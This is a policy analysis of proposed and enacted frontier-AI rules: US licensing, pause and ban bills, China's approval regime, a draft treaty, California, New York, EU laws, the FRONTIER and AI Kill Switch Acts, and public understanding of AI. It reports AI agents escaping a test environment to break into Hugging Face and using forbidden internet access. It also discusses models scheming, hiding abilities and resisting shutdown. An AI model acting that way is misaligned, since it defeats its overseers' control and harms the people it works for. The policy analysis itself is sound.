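The bill is less clear about when the duty to cooperate begins. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, which suggests the department could ask questions before the run begins. But it defines an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company could argue that it had no such system until the run passed that number.

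Testers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors" would try to break the model's safeguards, and the program would arrange classified assessments by outside bodies where feasible. The department would collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control and "scheming", in which a system deceives people about its abilities or aims. The definition of loss of control covers any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. This includes what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, but read literally it also includes a chatbot answering in English when its operator told it to use French.

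S. 2938 could still lead to licensing. Within 360 days, the Energy Department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department could propose changing the definition that sets the compute threshold, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution.

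### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His bill with Casar (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) combines a pause, a licensing requirement and a ban.

The pause in H.R. 10538 would generally cover models starting from 10^25 operations, a number that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains. Two other press reports differ on the pause's scope, and each gives part of this rule. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives a threshold of 10^25 operations. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would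 Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, writes that the department's head would have total authority to define "advanced" AI. The 10^25 starting point is a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would reach it in under twelve days, compared with almost four months for 10^26 operations.

During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. Taken literally, that would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety fault. The pause would start at once and last until the department had all its staff and had written clear rules. Because there is no end date, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

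After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and approval before each public deployment. Wilkins adds that the company would have to give the secretary complete access to its digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

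The permanent ban covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance across most domains and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors narrowed the first category before introducing the bill. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, and someone could argue that existing models already do that.

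Under a ban defined by ability, a developer may learn that it has broken the law only after it has built the system. The sponsors try to address this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill was aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced models without human input. These abilities are more practical targets because evaluators can test for them. But models can already write persuasive lies and useful AI code, so much would depend on how much of each ability the department tolerated.

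Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorization, its intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. It could also face what the bill's summary calls a "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, this means the company would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

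Some people who build these systems support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to "playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These statements don't show how many of their colleagues share the worry.

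The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, and its head, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for "a more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The lead formula from the case for chip controls shows why. If the United States stops at its present level while China keeps quadrupling its training compute every year, a tenfold American advantage in compute lasts about 1.7 years. That could be long enough to write rules and set up a department, but it would not be long enough for a pause that waits for a scientific breakthrough whose date no one can predict.

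Both versions were still in committee in November, and they expire with this Congress in early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants the new Democratic majority to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on its first day. More moderate Democrats have not committed themselves. In September, Trump said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in," and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. Congress could supersede the order by passing a law, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

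### What China already requires

China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued that year, apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Before launching such a service, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice officials can refuse approval.

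Under a 2024 technical standard, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Its testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

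By the end of 2024 China's Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services, so an approval system can handle a busy industry without closing it down. But checking whether a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects is much easier than checking whether a model could escape its operators' control. The measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese lab can therefore train a model of any size, and use it internally, without this approval.

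### A treaty to limit training

Sanders and Casar would have their new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted a possible version of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence and let people keep using existing AI.

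Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. It allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of a finished model, because developers could otherwise keep improving an old model without starting a large new run.

To check compliance, governments would find the chips and move them to monitored sites. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, a cluster of exactly 16 would take about 18 days to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22 operations and about five years to reach the prohibited threshold of 10^24. It could therefore do some monitored-scale work undetected, but it could not reach the prohibited range in a useful time unless its owner secretly combined it with others.

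Better algorithms weaken any limit on training compute, since each year 10^24 operations are enough to train a more capable model. The draft therefore also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods. Inspectors would find a small group's discoveries on paper much harder to detect than chips in a building. Enforcing the research restrictions would mean monitoring people as well as machines, and many who accept limits on data centers would object to that.

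According to the paper, its proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, although advances in AI could make it less effective. The paper acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. Hassabis and Amodei described a problem in which each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too, and the draft agreement tries to provide that assurance through inspection. The American bills could stop American companies, but no American law could assure Washington that China would stop.

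## The case for disclosure, audits and emergency orders instead of permission

Many lawmakers who want binding rules doubt that any agency can yet judge training plans well enough to license them. They would rely on disclosure, outside audits and emergency orders instead.

### Learning before licensing

A regulator who wrote detailed safety standards today would have to guess at much of their content. Under a disclosure law, each developer publishes its own precautions. The regulator can then compare companies, learn from incident reports which precautions failed, and make the better precautions mandatory. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

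Companies may not tell the truth about themselves, so supporters also want auditors with access to internal records. Some would add liability, which gives a company a financial reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost its victims $500 million, and a safeguard would cut its chance from 2 percent to 1 percent. A company that expects to pay the damages should be willing to spend up to $5 million on the safeguard. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents.

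Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The case for emergency orders is based on this limit.

### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model. The state cannot reject a framework for being weak, but it can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework.

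Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not have qualified as a loss of control.

Whistleblower protection is meant to reveal what a company omits from its reports. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

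SB 53 does not require an independent audit. Two other California bills, as proposed in 2025, dealt with auditors. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with the state. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. That protection could encourage developers to get certified, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

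New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill, shortly before the first draft of the FRONTIER Act appeared in June 2026.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which no California official can do under SB 53.

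| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
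| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; the heaviest duties apply above 10^25 operations | Documentation; for the largest models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion.

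### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives. The bill would create a national system for models above 10^26 operations. Developers' duties would grow with their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

- Every developer of such a model would publish a report when it released a new or substantially changed one, and would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
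- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. About every three months, it would send the department a summary of the risks from using its models internally.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private reviewer with a government license.

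The yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed reviewer judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough, so a company that follows weak rules could pass the audit and still get a bad review. The reviewer reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any problems.

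Because the company chooses and pays its reviewer, the department would write conflict-of-interest rules. It would also have to revoke a reviewer's license if models the reviewer approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill would shield reviewers from nearly all lawsuits over disasters. SB 813 would have given legal protection to the developer instead.

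Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On simple arithmetic, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion. But the people who would suffer the disaster may not be the ones who benefit from the model.

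The incident rules are stricter than California's because developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by July 23, three days after making the connection. It might even have had to file a report in late May, when one of its teams noticed an agent with forbidden internet access. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a company could dispute either date.

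The bill also lacks whistleblower protections, although an earlier June draft, the Great American AI Act, included some, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An employee could report an incident through a confidential channel that any member of the public can use, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it.

Another forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the duties of a proposed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days to write the minimum standards for frameworks and the rules for licensing reviewers, and would then have to read every incident report from developers. The bill creates the position in a single sentence of its definitions, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

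Trahan has been rewriting the bill and released a new outline on November 19. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

As introduced, H.R. 9925 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the risk by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

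The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, without warning the company if there was no time. The order would last up to 45 days, and courts could suspend it only on constitutional grounds. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. The final order would require a written finding of the risk.

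A final order would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to make a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not get around the order by copying that model's abilities into a new one.

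The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) addresses the more practical problem of whether a company can shut its system down at all. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Lieu argues that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version, since a sudden shutdown could disrupt a hospital or power grid that depends on the model.

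The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halved, the same amount would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and larger models would fall outside the law unless the department updated the definition.

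*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because Homeland Security could issue an order only after finding that a covered incident had already occurred. Covered incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that disobeyed an order could owe $20 million a day.

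The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have used this exception in July, since its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The government could have argued that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, but Congress could settle the question more easily by rewording the exception.

A kill switch also does nothing about open-weight models or stolen weights on other people's machines.

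The two bills conflict in one respect. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both as written, a company could challenge a Homeland Security shutdown order for bypassing that procedure.

### Whether states may go further

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that Rep. Trahan's office published in July names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of this kind of law. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. SB 53's whistleblower rules fall outside the three areas, so they might survive.

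Technology companies want one national rulebook. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's economist assumed rather than measured. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would override only a few duties on the largest developers.

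The administration has tried to get rid of state rules without waiting for Congress. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress does have that authority, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

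The June 2026 draft proposed a three-year freeze, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes one of them, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. Butler would have Congress match the strongest state protections.

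Trahan's November outline would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep laws that protect people better. A court would probably have to decide which laws those are by comparing each requirement separately. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, for example, is weaker than the bill's 72-hour deadline, but California protects whistleblowers and the bill does not. Companies would also still face different rules in different states. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, and the Associated Press reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on the issue.

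### Too weak, or a license in disguise

People who want licensing or a ban object that disclosure doesn't stop anything. Even the FRONTIER Act's licensed reviewer can only recommend changes. The bill would fine a company that ignored the reviewer, but it does not clearly penalize one that replied on time and rejected the advice. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly complains that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events.

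Supporters reply that a written record makes other kinds of pressure possible. A court can hold a company to promises it published, and a bad review can persuade customers to leave or Congress to act. The Secretary could also issue an emergency order based on the risk of a disaster, without waiting for one to happen. This reply is stronger for the FRONTIER Act than for SB 53, which gives nobody the power to stop a model. It also depends on the Secretary being willing to issue such an order against a leading American company.

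Opponents of regulation see the same duties as a gradual move toward licensing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, which sounds much like needing a permit. The White House has resisted even milder rules. It called Fiefia's Utah bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which centered on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, died in the state senate.

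But the disclosure statement only identifies the company, its offices, its owners and its contacts. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse it because a model looks dangerous, and the fine for failing to file is just $10,000 a day. In a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary has the burden of proof. The worry that these rules could lead to licensing is more reasonable. Once developers have to register and the government has licensed people to judge their precautions, Congress could make a good review a condition of training.

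## The case for public understanding as a condition of oversight

Disclosure laws produce safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but these put pressure on a company only if people outside it can tell a careful framework from a careless one. Some people conclude that licensing, disclosure and even chip controls will work poorly until the public knows more about AI.

### From bearing a risk to understanding it

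The argument starts from consent. If frontier AI could kill people who had no part in building it, those people should have a say in whether anyone takes the risk. In medicine, a patient's signature counts as consent only if the doctor has explained the operation. Eight billion people cannot each consent individually, so consent to AI has to come through governments, and voters who know nothing of the risk cannot really give it.

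Politicians have many demands on their time and mostly act on problems that voters notice. AI is becoming one of these. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told party members after the midterms that they were watching "the birth of a new political issue". But voters notice an electricity bill more easily than a model that hides its abilities from testers, so a poorly informed public might get action on data centers but none on loss of control.

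Expert advice does not remove the problem, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Evan Greer, who directs a digital rights group, says in Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), "We can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself." Greer still thinks people should believe the executives when they call their technology dangerous. Distrust of the industry is a good reason to want outside judges, but they could be government scientists or professors, so it supports independent expertise more directly than mass education. The public matters here mainly because somebody has to notice if the judges start siding with the companies.

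Finally, rules that the public does not understand may not last. When companies and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, there was no comparable pressure from voters to keep it. Yet bank capital requirements have lasted for decades, although hardly any depositor could explain them. Depositors do know roughly what bank regulation is for, and the public may not need to understand more than that for a rule to last.

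A modest version of the case is only that public understanding helps, because informed voters get better rules and keep them longer. The strong version is that no oversight is legitimate without public understanding. Taken literally, this would stop Congress from regulating AI until voters caught up, while companies went on training models. Supporters can avoid that result by also requiring informed public consent before anyone builds superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute comes close to this in its 2025 statement, which makes strong public support one condition for lifting a ban. Supporters of the strong version must also say how much understanding is enough. Expecting voters to follow the technical details would be too strict, because Congress could then hardly pass a law on food safety.

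### Lippmann, Dewey and the insurance voters

The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought that most citizens could never judge technical policy, however good their schools. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people respond to inaccurate pictures in their heads, put together from news reports and stereotypes. He wanted independent bureaus of experts to establish the facts for officials while staying separate from the people who made the decisions. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he admitted that he followed public affairs for a living and still could not find time to do what democratic theory expected of him, and he saw no reason to expect it of people with other jobs.

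Lippmann left the public the smaller task of choosing a side in a crisis by looking at outward signs, such as whether a party would submit its claims to open inquiry or whether a rule came with a clear way to revise it. Voters can apply tests like these to AI without technical training. For example, they can see why it matters who chooses the White House accord's outside auditors.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but rejected his remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he replied that experts who govern without the public lose touch with its needs and become a class with interests of their own. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey thought ordinary people had to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, without having to investigate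 for themselves. He believed they could learn to make these judgments if researchers shared their results more widely and public debate improved.

Dewey's comparison of the public to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches, suits harms that people can feel, such as a program that wrongly rejects job applicants. It suits loss of control much less well, because by the time people feel the harm, it may be too late to reverse it. They would have to learn from small failures before a large one.

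Both men assumed that judging a policy takes a good deal of knowledge, whether or not citizens could acquire it. The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested that assumption in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994). In November 1988, Californians faced five complicated, competing ballot measures on insurance. Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, asking what they knew about the measures and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. Voters who knew few details but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed voters, while those who knew neither voted differently. The survey cannot prove that knowing the industry's position caused the difference, since voters who knew it may have been unusual in other ways.

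In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when such a cue can be useful. The listener has to believe that the speaker knows the subject and wants a similar outcome. If their interests differ, a penalty for lying or a good chance of being caught can still make the speaker believable.

AI companies give voters a more confusing cue than the insurers did. An insurer that opposed a measure to cut premiums had an obvious motive. When Anthropic supports chip controls, or OpenAI asks for national regulation, the company may fear its own technology, hope to burden its competitors, or both. Voters could learn more from the kind of reviewer the FRONTIER Act proposes, who could lose a license for approving a dangerous model.

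### Three things called AI education

People use "AI education" and "AI literacy" for different kinds of learning:

- **Skill in using AI** includes giving a chatbot clear instructions, checking its work and building software with it.
- **Knowledge of risks and limits** includes knowing that models make things up, that criminals can clone a voice, and that agents sometimes do things nobody asked for.
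- **The ability to take part in decisions** means knowing who decides whether a company may train or release a model, what the proposed rules would change, and how to influence them.

People can have one kind of understanding of AI without another. A programmer who works with AI agents all day may not know whether a company must tell anyone when one escapes, while a nurse who never uses a chatbot may be able to question a senator about it. The case for public understanding mostly depends on people being able to take part in decisions and knowing enough about the risks to make their participation worthwhile.

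### What laws and schools teach

Article 4 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act's definition of literacy covers the skill to use a system sensibly and an awareness of the harm it could do. One of the recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, adds that literacy should "enable democratic control". But the duty covered only employees and others who operate a system for the company, not the people the system affects.

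The European Commission later proposed to remove even this duty and have governments promote literacy instead, as Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* explains. Member states wanted a voluntary arrangement, while the European Parliament wanted a more detailed obligation. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the compromise as an "obligation of means", which requires companies to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result.

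The new Article 4 took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies must "take measures to support" AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Lawmakers said the old duty was too heavy for smaller firms. A company that offers a reasonable course now seems to comply even if its staff learn little. The Commission must publish examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives.

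American federal policy on AI education concentrates on skills. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed in April, set up a task force, a national student competition, teacher training and more AI apprenticeships. It mentions "critical thinking" and the goal of making students responsible participants "in the workforce", but it contains nothing about AI's dangers or how the public might help govern it. The government's web page *AI education* gives the aim as maintaining America's "global dominance" in the technology. The order also requires agencies to seek partnerships with leading AI industry organizations to develop school materials. Anyone who doubts that the industry can judge itself has reason to question this arrangement.

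The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, recommends that Congress add AI training to existing school and apprenticeship programs, fund more research on how AI changes particular job tasks, and help land-grant universities develop youth programs. It also recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies can understand frontier models' capabilities. Lippmann might have approved of this arrangement, in which officials understand the models and workers use them.

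School programs in other countries also start by teaching students to use AI. Estonia's AI Leap program, launched in 2025, aimed to give about 20,000 upper secondary students access to AI tools and to train their teachers. Beijing told its schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year from autumn 2025. A joint framework for schools from the European Commission and the OECD, published in draft in 2025, divided AI literacy into engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. It also covered AI's effects on society and the environment, but a pupil could master all four areas without learning who decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

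### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is meant to give a small group of ordinary people the time and help that Lippmann thought the public lacked. Organizers invite people at random and choose a group that resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. Members hear from and question experts who disagree with each other, discuss the evidence with trained moderators, and agree on recommendations. A government may promise to reply but usually remains free to reject the advice.

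EPFL, a Swiss university, organized a citizens' assembly on AI for Switzerland's French-speaking region. The national statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and by age from 16 upward, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens Assembly AI 2025*. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 members produced 20 proposals, centered on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organizers also surveyed 734 residents beforehand to record what people thought without deliberation.

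James Fishkin, a political scientist, devised the deliberative poll in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to hold moderated discussions and question experts. They then repeat the survey. The aim is to estimate what the public would think if it had time to study the issue, so participants do not have to agree.

A deliberative poll usually has hundreds of participants, so it measures opinion more accurately than a smaller group would. If 30 percent of a population holds some view, the share in a random group of 40 would usually fall between 18 and 43 percent. In a random group of 400, it would usually fall between about 25 and 35 percent. Both ranges assume that everyone invited takes part. People who already care about AI are probably more likely to accept, and balancing the group by age and sex does not correct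 for that.

Whoever runs an assembly or a poll also chooses the question. In 2023, for example, Meta commissioned a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, a narrower question than whether to build more powerful ones.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that people who believe in deliberation still have to work out which AI questions suit an assembly. Ordinary people seem well placed to say how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, but they have less to add on whether a compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26.

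DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles* reports that organizers have run more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide, but calls them slow, expensive and hard to scale. AI can change a lot while an assembly is meeting. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly for Britain, which would at least save the time needed to set up a new one. For decisions that affect several countries, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) presented five designs. One would feed citizens' views into scientific reports and global summits, and another would link local discussions that follow a common format.

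An assembly of 40 people leaves everyone else as uninformed as before. Its report could still help other voters, as the insurance industry's position helped voters in Lupia's study, because the members have studied the subject and most have no financial stake in it. The report can help only if voters hear about the assembly and trust the people who ran it.

### Incident reports and campaigns

Dewey's approach requires small failures that people can learn from, and incident reports would provide them if they were made public. Most proposals, however, send the reports to an agency first. California exempts individual reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymous yearly summary. Secrecy can protect security details and may encourage companies to be frank, but voters cannot tell from such a summary which company keeps having accidents.

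In *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, former Federal Trade Commission lawyers Laroia and Slaiman (2026) call for a public information campaign like the Truth campaign against smoking, which used money from a legal settlement with tobacco companies. They say most of what people hear about AI comes from companies with little reason to encourage skepticism. Their campaign would mainly teach AI's risks and limits, including that chatbots make things up and that companies can train future models on what users tell them. It would also teach workers their rights when an employer uses AI to watch them.

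Advocacy groups aim more directly at political decisions. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes an $8 million advertising campaign that the Future of Life Institute paid for. One advertisement tells viewers that machines cannot raise children and that "we should have a say" in AI's future. Such an advertisement can make people want a say, but it does little to help them decide how to use it.

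Other campaigners take the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s as their model. Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because the arguments were technical. Lovely (2026) recounts in *Freeze AI!* how activists combined her simple demand with widespread public education and put it on ballots covering about a third of the American electorate. People didn't have to learn the details of each missile to join a debate that specialists had dominated. But a simple demand can also hide hard questions, such as which training runs an AI freeze would cover and how inspectors would check them.

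Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, began a seven-figure campaign modeled on the nuclear freeze movement in early December 2026. It wants to halt all frontier AI development, and its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, according to the Associated Press. The group had already called a student and worker walkout for October 20, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United and Public Citizen among its partners. In *Our Plan*, the group plans to build a coalition in 2027, press candidates in 2028 and have binding federal rules in place by January 1, 2030. It writes about turning anger into "real political power" and much less about teaching people how AI works.

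Critics question how much of this movement is grassroots. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, which launched on August 28, offered organizers $2,000 a week and employed a strategist who also worked for the Center for AI Safety. Paying organizers is ordinary in politics and does not make the supporters' worries less sincere. But Protos also found that the group's public pages named no donors, which makes it harder for voters to judge whose position the group represents. The voters Lupia studied could use the insurance industry's position because they knew it came from the industry.

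## The case against restricting chips and training

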